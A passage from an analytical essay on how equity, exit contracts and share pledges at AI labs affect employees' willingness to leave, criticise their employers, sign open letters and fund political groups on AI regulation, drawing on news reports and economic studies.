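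These terms would address OpenAI's exit agreement more directly than SB 53 does, because they protect people who have already left and override what they have signed. But like SB 53, the bill covers reports to the authorities or within the company, and neither gives a former employee a general right to criticise her old lab in public and keep her shares.

### A price on speech and a bias from ownership

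OpenAI's exit documents prove that a leading lab used equity to discourage criticism, but not that owning equity biases anyone's judgment. People sometimes cite the episode as proof of both.

Under the contract, the imaginary researcher could keep her $5 million if she stayed silent, but risked losing all of it if she criticised OpenAI. Owning equity alone would give her much less reason to stay silent. If her criticism lowered the company's value by 1 per cent, she would lose $50,000.

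The contract could also have silenced her without changing what she believed. She might have thought OpenAI reckless, known why she wasn't saying so, and told the truth in an anonymous survey. The doctors and mortgage bankers in the field studies were under no such ban, so if their financial interests affected them, it was by changing what they sincerely thought. OpenAI could lift the ban on a critic with a letter, but that would not correct an employee's honest but biased estimate of the danger.

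The letters of 23 May 2024 help to separate these effects roughly, because after them most former employees no longer faced a contractual penalty for criticising OpenAI, while their holdings were unchanged. If the contract had been the main reason for their silence, public criticism should have risen soon afterwards. Several former employees did sign an open letter on AI risks twelve days later, but the publicity about the contracts could have encouraged them as much as their release did. Those who stayed silent may have been content, or worried about their confidentiality agreements, their friends at the company or the value of their shares.

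The silence of former staff before that date is even harder to interpret. It isn't evidence that they were satisfied with OpenAI's safety work, or that their shares had made them optimistic, because many of them risked losing a fortune by criticizing the company.

Equity makes this kind of contract more powerful because a company can keep control of private shares for years after an employee has earned them, whereas it can't easily take back salary she has already spent. A stock market listing weakens that control, because former employees can sell their vested shares without the company's help once the lock-up ends. OpenAI hasn't listed, so its former employees still depend on its next tender offer.

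## What staff have signed together and what they fund in politics

OpenAI's exit contracts discouraged former employees from criticizing the company. Six months before those contracts became public, OpenAI's staff had jointly defied its board, and since then employees of several labs have signed letters asking for outside checks on their industry. A letter is better evidence of what people believe if signing it was risky. Judging each letter therefore requires knowing how many people signed it, how many could have, what their employer wanted and what they stood to lose.

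### The revolt of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the three directors holding out resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned to the company within days.

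The timing is the main reason to think money drove the revolt. Investors led by Thrive Capital were planning to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was proceeding on the assumption that it could lure Altman back. Employees could therefore reasonably think the sale depended on him.

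OpenAI's employees could have lost most of their vested equity if everyone had moved to Microsoft. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* estimates that technical staff earned at least $925,000 a year, about a third of it in cash. On those figures, an engineer with two years' service had vested at least $1.2 million of equity, even at its price when granted. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Microsoft's plan would leave OpenAI's other investors "holding the bag", and employees with equity would have been in much the same position.

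Some employees later said they had never wanted to go to Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises a Business Insider report from that December, in which current and former staff described Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic and mentioned the money they would have lost by moving. Their statements to the reporter were not made under oath, but they had little reason to invent a financial motive that made them look worse.

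Their account still doesn't prove that they wanted Altman back for the money. Employees who were loyal to him or liked their teams would also have preferred OpenAI to Microsoft and could have made the same bluff.

The bluff also carried little risk. Signatories said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, PYMNTS reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. That promise explains why they dared to sign, but not why they wanted Altman back.

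The board's silence may have mattered more. The board gave staff few details about what Altman had done, then appointed two interim chief executives in three days. The second, Emmett Shear, had just arrived and had no years of accumulated equity to protect, but he still promised to investigate how the board had removed Altman and said the process had "seriously damaged our trust".

Fear that the company would collapse seems to have changed the mind of at least one person who knew the board's reasons. Ilya Sutskever reportedly played a key part in the dismissal, but by Monday he deeply regretted it and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. Ignorance of what Altman had done can't explain his reversal. As a co-founder, though, he probably also had a large financial stake.

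Money and peer pressure may have worked together. An employee who thought only about her own money had little reason to add one more signature, but her colleagues together had a great deal of wealth to save, which gave them a reason to press her to sign. Once most of them had signed, refusing would also have made her conspicuous, particularly if Altman came back.

So few people didn't sign that these motives are almost impossible to separate. But the near-unanimity does rule out the explanation that staff signed only to protect what they could sell in the planned sale. If a fifth of the staff, 154 people, had joined too recently to sell anything, at least 85 per cent of them must have signed, even if all 23 people who didn't sign were in this group. The newcomers did have unvested units that a collapse would have made worthless, so they may have been protecting future wealth.

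In the text that DailyAI published, employees described their safety work with pride and accused the board of undermining "our mission and company", so the letter was not a call for faster development either. Many may have sincerely thought they were protecting safety work. But the directors they defeated had a duty to put OpenAI's charitable mission ahead of its investors' returns. Employees with equity can thus overrule a board, whatever their motives.

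### Letters asking for outside checks

Thirteen people signed "A Right to Warn" in June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They asked labs not to ban criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023, so the eleven would have been about 1.4 per cent of the staff even if all of them had still worked there.

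Signing was risky because OpenAI had given up its threat to cancel equity less than two weeks earlier and still decided who could join share sales. The Hill reports that six of the thirteen signatories stayed anonymous. Platformer criticised the letter for giving few details of what the companies had done wrong. The signatories may have left out details to protect their shares, or because confidentiality agreements forbade them to say more. They said that such agreements restricted them.

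In September 2024, about 120 current and former lab employees signed a letter supporting SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). OpenAI opposed the bill, saying it would slow innovation. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counts 113 signatories, including 37 who worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

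If OpenAI was right about the bill, those 15 people supported a law that would reduce the value of their own shares. The loss might have been small, because the bill covered every developer in California that spent at least $100 million on training a model, and OpenAI's main competitors would have borne similar costs. The signatories also stood to gain whistleblower protection. Even so, they contradicted their employer on a pending political decision, so their support is better evidence of conviction than a letter about AI in general.

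However, the letter is evidence about very few people, since its fifteen signatories from OpenAI were less than 2 per cent of the company's staff. The others may have disliked the bill, feared the consequences of signing or never seen the letter. Anthropic's employees took less of a risk by signing. Dario Amodei had written in August that parts of the amended bill could meaningfully reduce serious risks, though he still had concerns about other parts, and his co-founder Chris Olah signed the letter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later, according to KQED, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back its successor, SB 53.

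In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. They urged their own leaders to refuse too, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, so the signatories were asking their employers to turn down revenue. But one military contract matters little to companies of this size, so the letter shows independence from management more than willingness to lose money.

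### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest letter about speed itself, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. In it, lab employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatories in a copy saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) and 1,224 a day later (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

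Of the original signatories, 533 (47 per cent) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff when it listed four months later, so at least a tenth of its employees had signed. If OpenAI had between 5,000 and 8,000 staff, which is only a guess, 4 to 7 per cent of them signed. At Google and Meta the share was very roughly one in a thousand, but most of their employees don't work on AI models.

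| Letter | Signatories | Rough share of staff | Employers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Altman's return, 2023 | 747 | 97% of OpenAI | OpenAI's board opposed it |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | 13 | at most 1.4% of OpenAI | OpenAI had just dropped its threat to cancel equity |
| For SB 1047, 2024 | 113 to 120 | under 2% of OpenAI | OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic cautiously favoured it |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | 1,134 at launch | at least 10% of Anthropic, perhaps 4–7% of OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

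The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed this letter. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it. An employee of either company could hardly harm her career by signing, although people who signed while the letter was still circulating may not have known that their company would endorse it. The Next Web mentions no endorsement from Google or Meta. Their employees perhaps took a slightly larger risk, but Fortune (2026) lists senior colleagues from both companies among the signatories, including Meta's chief scientist.

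Even so, 267 people, or 24 per cent, signed anonymously. The share was 46 per cent for "A Right to Warn", but only 13 people signed it, so the comparison is rough. Some employees evidently still expected that signing by name would hurt their standing with managers, future employers or the public.

Signing the letter cost almost nothing financially. Suppose it made a shared six-month delay one percentage point more likely. If that delay would cost the average Anthropic employee $3.2 million, as assumed earlier, her expected loss would be $32,000, or about $28 for each of the 1,134 signatures. An employee can therefore sign sincerely and still resist a delay when the decision is hers.

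The comments people left with their signatures are more informative. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" that no company would stop alone. Several others also wanted a slowdown only if everyone joined in, and Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, added that America should keep its lead. A shareholder would also prefer a joint slowdown, because it costs her less than if her company paused alone. But so would a person who cared only about safety and thought that a lone pause would give the lead to someone less careful.

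A few people went further. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was adding to the race. Toby Scales of Google Cloud wrote that "the demands of capital markets" must not be the only force shaping AI. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". A slowdown would cost an average colleague a few million dollars on paper, so Bennett either considered that loss trivial compared with the danger or hadn't thought about his shares.

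Only about a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed by launch day, compared with 97 per cent of OpenAI's in 2023, although people gave up little by signing either time. In 2023 everyone at OpenAI faced an emergency over a single weekend, whereas many people at Anthropic may not have heard of the other letter before it came out. Those circumstances could easily explain the difference, so it is only weak evidence that employees mobilise much more readily to save their company, and their wealth with it, than to ask for a slower industry.

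### Money for and against AI rules

Political donations cost more than signatures. An American super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Public First started a few months later to counter it and favours tighter rules.

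Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future a total of $25 million in 2025, split equally between them. That was about half of the $50.3 million it raised that year, NOTUS reports. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm owns part of OpenAI, had given $25 million each by March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

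Such a gift could easily be a good investment for somebody as rich as Brockman. The couple would recover their $25 million if lighter regulation raised the value of his $30 billion stake by about 0.08 per cent. An engineer with $10 million of shares who gave $200,000 would need a rise of 2 per cent, which her gift would be very unlikely to cause. Financial self-interest can therefore explain a founder's political gifts much better than an ordinary employee's.

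Self-interest may still not be Brockman's reason for giving. He says he gave in a personal capacity, and has written that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". Before he and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting Donald Trump in September 2025, his largest political donation had been $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. He began giving large sums when he was already extremely rich and governments were starting to regulate AI, which fits both self-interest and a sincere belief that AI policy had become important.

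On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network. *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI told its staff the same week that it would make no such gifts but that employees were free to support whomever they liked. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million of his own money and that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections.

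Amodei's gift was about 0.005 per cent of the value of his stake at the listing, so he too could gain from it if the rules he favours helped Anthropic even slightly. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Anthropic's position has also hurt the company by making it enemies in the Trump administration. Its donations can't show whether it is acting from conviction or commercial interest.

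The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. Sledge reports that they spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, a Democrat who had written an AI safety bill in New York's state legislature. He lost in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### OpenAI's staff against its president

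Federal filings list the names and employers of people who donate more than $200, so reporters can compare employees' donations with their bosses'. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, while Brockman was funding Bores's opponents. Anthropic's employees gave to the same side as their chief executive.

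Some OpenAI staff also supported the Guardrails Alliance, a $5 million super PAC that technology workers and unions launched in June 2026 to counter Silicon Valley's money (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for it. Seven current employees and one former employee took part, according to Omni's *Anställda på Open AI gav pengar till motståndsgrupp*, a Swedish summary of a Wired report. But one of them, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 himself, so the others may have contributed little.

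Cerón Uribe has worked on reducing AI's harms to society since he joined OpenAI in 2022. He said he feared this research would be wasted unless it led to rules holding private companies responsible. Few researchers on an ordinary salary could give away $200,000. He had been at OpenAI long enough to qualify for its October 2025 share sale, but whether he took part isn't public.

At a tense meeting in May 2026, OpenAI staff also pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to explain its links to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI said publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. Two of its researchers, Jason Wolfe and Shantanu Jain, welcomed the statement under their own names, and Wolfe wrote that he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC.

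Transformer doubts that the separation was as complete as OpenAI claimed. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, and the head of an affiliated group told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his funders. OpenAI and the super PAC denied that OpenAI had given any money.

Ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told staff on the company's internal chat that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Leading the Future had said the couple would give another $25 million. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits employees with the reversal, and Brockman's message supports that view.

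But the money was already late before the meeting in May, because in February the super PAC had expected it by the end of March. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that the super PAC received $25 million that quarter, but the donors' running totals imply that this came from Andreessen and Horowitz. Brockman may have had doubts for other reasons, or staff may have begun complaining earlier than Transformer's account suggests.

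OpenAI also changed its positions. After staff objected to its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, it withdrew that support and endorsed a much stronger bill. Public hostility to AI was growing at the same time, so the staff objections may not have been the only cause. Even so, employees openly objected to their president's politics and gave money to his opponents while they still owned shares in the company.

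### Whether donations follow shares, employers or convictions

Brockman and his employees owned the same stock but supported different sides, which suggests that shareholdings did not decide whom people supported. Some employees may think that regulation would help OpenAI by burdening smaller rivals, but in that case Brockman would have had far more to gain from it than they did. OpenAI and Anthropic employees supported the same candidate even though they own stock in competing companies.

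The company's position is a better guide to staff donations at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because Anthropic's staff and management gave to the same side. The filings don't show whether employees followed Amodei or joined because they already agreed with him. At OpenAI, staff had little reason to think a donation to Bores would please their managers, though Lehane had told them in a memo that they were free to make one.

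Prior conviction best explains the ordinary employees' behavior, especially that of someone like Cerón Uribe, who was already working on the harms he wanted laws to prevent. His job may have strengthened that conviction, just as arguing one side of a debate strengthened the students' convictions in the experiments. For founders, conviction and financial interest are much harder to separate.

All of this comes from a small minority of staff. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees, the seven who funded the Guardrails Alliance were about one in 700, and people worried enough to donate are not typical of their colleagues. The filings don't list how many shares anyone owns, so nobody can check whether employees with larger stakes gave less to Bores than others with similar views. Equity probably affects how much employees can give more than it affects which side they choose. Anthropic's lock-up will end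 well before the 2028 elections, so many more of its employees will have cash to spend on politics by then.

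## Individuals: whether vested wealth frees people to leave and criticise

People who defend lab equity say it makes staff independent, because a researcher who has sold enough shares never to need another salary can tell her managers what she thinks and leave if they ignore her. Critics say equity gives her a reason to stay and makes her careful about what she says. Both can be right, because the effect depends on whether her equity has vested and whether she has sold it.

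Suppose three researchers each have $10 million, in different forms. All three resign and criticise their lab, and the criticism lowers its share price by 5 per cent.

| Her $10 million | Lost by resigning | Lost when the price falls |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | $10 million | Nothing, because she no longer owns any |
| Vested shares | Nothing | $500,000 |
| Cash from shares she has sold | Nothing | Nothing |

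If unvested equity keeps people from leaving, resignations should cluster after vesting dates. If cash frees people to leave and criticise, staff who have sold a lot of equity should do both more often than equally worried colleagues who couldn't sell. People with vested but unsold shares should leave as readily as people with cash, but criticise their old employer less.

Vested options can also keep people from leaving. Many companies cancel options that a former employee hasn't exercised within about 90 days of leaving, so someone who leaves a private company may need a lot of cash for the exercise price and tax to avoid losing them.

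### Seven people who spoke out

The best-known critics from inside the labs had very different amounts at stake.

| Person | Left | Gave up or put at risk | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | No known loss | Any Alphabet shares, which he was free to sell |
| William Saunders | OpenAI, February 2024 | Unvested units | Vested units, value not public |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Unvested units, and vested units worth about 85% of his family's net worth | The vested units, after OpenAI backed down |
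| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Unvested units, and probably his vested units for a few days | Vested units, value not public |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, November 2024 | Probably little of his first grant | Vested units, value and any sales not public |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | All his Anthropic equity | OpenAI equity, which he later promised to safety groups |
| Evan Hubinger | Still at Anthropic | Nothing so far | Holdings not public |

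Kokotajlo's choice is the hardest to explain by money. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which put at risk vested units that The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million, and he expected to be left with roughly $300,000. If wealth frees people to speak, he should have been among the least likely to do so.

Leike wrote on 17 May 2024 that safety had come second to new products at OpenAI. The company didn't drop its threat to cancel vested equity until six days later, so he probably took a similar risk, although someone as prominent as him could easily find another job. He joined Anthropic before the end of the month. Anthropic options granted that year had grown enormously in value by the time of the listing, so leaving OpenAI may well have made him richer, though he couldn't have known that in 2024. Still, a researcher who moves to a rival lab exchanges a financial stake in the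 old lab for one in the new lab.

Saunders told a Senate committee in September 2024 that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI. By then the company had released most former staff from their non-disparagement terms. Adler left OpenAI after about four years, long enough for a typical first grant to vest in full, and said in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him. Between his departure and that statement, SoftBank offered to buy shares from current and former employees. Adler may have been waiting to sell before speaking, or he may just have wanted two months' rest, and it isn't public whether he sold any shares.

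Hinton left Google at 75, a decade after selling it a three-person start-up for $44 million. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering how doing so affected Google. Of the seven, he best fits the idea that wealth frees people to leave and criticise, though at his age he might have retired anyway.

Coxon's case is the most informative, because he had worked at two labs and held shares in only one. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. On a four-year schedule, he would have received an eighth of his grant by waiting. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still held equity in OpenAI, where he had spent three years. His resignation post condemned both companies alike, accusing them of "gambling with our lives",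 although he should have been gentler with OpenAI if shares keep people quiet.

According to an AFP interview in The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he told an audience at Stanford in November that his OpenAI stake was "blood money" and that he was keeping it because he liked money. People mocked him on social media, and a few days later he committed to giving its whole value to AI safety organisations. The stake may have made it easier for him to leave Anthropic, so his case somewhat supports the idea that vested wealth frees people to leave, and counts against the idea that it silences them afterwards.

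Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably" after their stock had vested. Mills is guessing about the vesting. Google's staff usually receive shares in regular instalments, so there is no single date after which they can leave without giving up unvested shares.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon's post the next day while still employed there. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as agreeing with Coxon about the danger and adding that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

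In theory, employees with shares would talk about AI in general but avoid criticising their own lab. Yet Hubinger said something unflattering about his own lab, Anthropic, two months before its listing. He may have risked little, because Anthropic's managers say similar things and warned investors of existential risks in the filing they published that October. An employee who called a particular Anthropic product unsafe to use would test the managers' tolerance much more.

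### The people missing from the list

All six people in the table who left had some vested equity, at the lab they were leaving or an earlier one. This is weak evidence that vested wealth helps people speak, because most people who have worked at a lab for a year or two have vested something. If 90 per cent of everyone who leaves has vested equity, there is a 53 per cent chance that six leavers chosen at random would all have it.

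The list of seven also leaves out everyone who was worried but said nothing publicly. Reporters can write about researchers who resign in public, but they can't count the colleagues who stayed for the next vesting date, left quietly or argued their case in internal meetings. Measuring the effect of equity would require knowing how many employees were seriously worried, what each of them owned, and what they did. The labs have the figures on ownership and resignations but haven't published them, and they may not know who was worried.

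A few prominent cases are enough to show that some people leave despite having unvested equity, and that some criticise their company while owning vested shares. Estimating how many people equity does deter from leaving or speaking out requires studies of whole workforces.

### Turnover around vesting dates

In *The Option to Quit* (2018), Serdar Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep studied American companies that grant options to a broad range of employees. Turnover fell in the years after a large grant, then rose in the third year, when options commonly finish vesting, by about as much as it had fallen in total. For example, if a grant kept 20 people a year from leaving for three years, about 60 extra people would leave once it vested. They conclude that such grants mostly delay departures.

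Companies might give options when they expect staff to stay anyway, so the study also used unexpected changes in the value of unvested options. The results again suggested that the options themselves kept people from leaving. This is good evidence for golden handcuffs, but it covers departures for every reason, and people who want to leave for reasons of conscience may respond differently.

A three-year delay matters more in AI than in most industries. A researcher who became alarmed when OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023 and waited three years to say so would have spoken in 2026, after the labs had released several more generations of models. But the labs' staff may not show such a clear jump in departures. After the cliff, shares usually vest every month or quarter, and companies often add new grants before the old ones finish vesting, so an employee who leaves usually gives up some unvested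 shares.

### What happens after a listing

When a company lists on the stock market, employees can sell their shares, and some leave. Shai Bernstein, in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), compared American companies that completed a listing with those that applied and withdrew. A company might withdraw because its research was going badly, which would distort the comparison. Bernstein therefore used Nasdaq movements in the two months after a company applied. A falling market makes withdrawal more likely but has little to do with the quality of one company's inventors.

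After going public, companies lost skilled inventors, and those who stayed produced less influential patents. The companies also hired new inventors and bought technology from outside. Patent quality fell less where the chief executive was also chairman and so had less to fear from shareholders, which suggests that market pressure was part of the cause. Anthropic's founders control a majority of votes on most matters, so its researchers may notice less change than researchers at most companies that go public.

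If the same pattern appears at Anthropic, many of the people who leave will have joined when it was small and its safety mission was a larger part of its appeal. Their replacements will hold options or RSUs granted near the current share price. Options with a high exercise price reward risk more than older options with a low one, so a listing could free some cautious people to leave and be replaced by less cautious ones.

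Using American census records, Tania Babina, Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie found in *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017) that going public led more of a company's employees to leave for start-ups but didn't change how many left for established companies. They attribute this partly to the new wealth of employees with stock, who could afford a riskier job. This is the most direct support for the claim that money gives employees freedom, but employees who leave for a start-up aren't necessarily protesting. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and a wealthy researcher who leaves Anthropic may well start another company that competes in the same race.

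### Lottery winners

Because lotteries award money at random, they show the effects of sudden wealth separately from the effects of people's choice of where to work. In a 2017 study of Swedish players, David Cesarini and colleagues found that winners cut their yearly earnings by about 1.1 per cent of the prize. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found a cut of about 2.3 per cent of the prize for American households.

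At those rates, $10 million would lower a lab employee's earnings by $110,000 to $230,000 a year. Base salaries for staff software engineers at Anthropic run from $350,000 to $850,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. The lottery results imply that a typical employee would work somewhat less, or that some would stop and the rest would work as much as before. A holding of $44 million would lower earnings by $480,000 to $1 million a year, which is most or all of such a salary. Few lottery winners receive close to that much, so the second estimate is much less reliable.

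Lab employees may also be more attached to their work than most people. Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao surveyed lottery winners in 2004 and found that winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their lives and if they had won less. A researcher who thinks she is building the most important technology in history, or protecting the world from it, is likely to stay even if she is very rich.

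Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green examined lottery winners' political views in *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (2006). Larger prizes made winners more hostile to inheritance taxes but hardly changed their broader views about inequality or government. A newly rich lab employee might similarly turn against a rule that threatens her shares without changing her general opinion of AI's dangers.

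Selling shares doesn't always leave an employee with spare money. One Anthropic employee, writing in an online discussion, believed that many colleagues had used the proceeds of earlier sales to exercise more of their options, to save tax and have more to give away later. Employees who did this still depend on Anthropic's share price as much as before, so a study that counted them as cashed out would misjudge their position.

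### Who stays at the labs

The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that two-year staff retention was 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. DeepMind's staff could sell their shares soon after vesting, yet they stayed almost as reliably as staff at Anthropic and more reliably than staff at OpenAI, both private companies. This suggests that locked-up shares were not the main thing keeping people. However, the figures predate most of the rise in Anthropic's value, and differences in management or morale could easily outweigh the effect of equity.

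More recent comments suggest that equity discourages people from leaving. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, a Romanian summary of a CNN report, quotes Andrew Benson, the founder of the share marketplace Hill. Benson said that very few people had left Anthropic and that they had known how much leaving would cost them. He also said that joining early mattered more than seniority, so a junior employee hired in 2023 or 2024 had probably done better than a senior one hired at the start of 2026. Benson follows the value of employees' shares closely, but he offered no evidence about why they stay. People also like working for a successful company, and many would have stayed at Anthropic even if it had paid only in cash.

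DeepMind's researchers can sell their shares more freely, and some have used that freedom to join a competitor. A quarter of those who leave now go to Anthropic, according to The Business Index's newsletter *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026). They may prefer Anthropic's approach to safety, its research or the chance of larger gains. Shares that are easy to sell seem to make it easier to change labs, but only a few people use that freedom to leave the industry.

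Before the listing, Dario Amodei reportedly worried that large sums would make it harder to keep employees who were committed to Anthropic's mission. On the day trading began, Palazzolo raised the same question in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* By early December, no wave of departures had become public. The most prominent report was about Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, who had already announced that he was leaving. An account on X that tracks moves between labs then claimed he was going to OpenAI, according to Sina's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026). The claim is unconfirmed, and joining OpenAI would be an unlikely way to protest against racing.

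Two weeks is too short to judge. Employees could sell only a small part of their holdings at first, and anyone thinking of leaving may want to see how the share price settles. If cash frees people to leave, departures should rise in the months after early 2027, when employees can sell much more of their holdings. If unvested equity keeps them from leaving, departures should depend more on each person's vesting dates.

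### Shares promised to charity

Many Anthropic employees plan to give away much of what they own, which might weaken their personal interest in the share price. About half the staff take part in the company's donation programme (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, which Anthropic matches one for one.

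TechCrunch estimated that, at a share price of $95, employees had pledged about $23 billion and Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion. Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. The employee pledges, Anthropic's addition and the fund were together worth about $156 billion, or about $144 billion four days later, when the price had fallen to $87.64.

Each founder has promised more, but the promise is less binding. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and the pledged shares are worth $112 billion at the listing price. But Anthropic describes the pledges in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could have a change of mind and keep everything. A founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion of a $20 billion stake.

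Little of this money has reached charities yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Some will use a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants to charities over time. Donors get the tax deduction when they put the shares in, but no law sets a deadline for paying the money out. Adam Nash expects AI workers to give faster than earlier donors did, though he has a business interest in saying so because his company, Daffy, runs such funds for Anthropic's staff. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes.

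Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety, and charities for poor households and wild animals are preparing for it too. But some wealth from Anthropic already supports the field. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, is a major donor to AI safety groups. Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, and Cari Tuna run Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion to causes that include AI safety. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the two had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally.

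Such gifts could pay for researchers and watchdogs who don't depend on a lab for their salaries, and for jobs for people who resign. But the gifts could also spread the conflict of interest to their recipients. A safety group that hopes for grants from Anthropic's staff has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, and its budget may shrink if the shares fall. As in medicine, donors might distort the debate without changing anyone's mind, by funding the critics they find reasonable.

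The match also favours some kinds of dissent over others, because it covers gifts to charities, which American law bars from supporting candidates and allows to do only limited lobbying. Coxon thinks only political action will slow the labs down. In the same online discussion, an Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their equity wondered whether the pledge had been a mistake, because political gifts might do more good.

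### Whether a pledge removes the bias

That employee also conceded that money pledged to charity "is still a source of bias". Suppose a long-serving employee has $10 million in vested shares and pledges half. She keeps $5 million, and with Anthropic's match her chosen charities will receive $20 million. If the share price falls by 10 per cent, she loses $500,000 instead of the $1 million she would have lost without the pledge, but the charities lose $2 million. The pledge halves her personal financial interest in a high share price, but it also gives her a charitable interest four times as large in dollars as the personal one she keeps.

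The Public Benefit Fund adds to the effect. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's board may give the fund another 2 per cent of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. The first such rise would come at about $124.50 a share, which would make the extra shares worth around $42 billion. An employee who cares about the fund's causes therefore has reason to hope the share price reaches that level soon.

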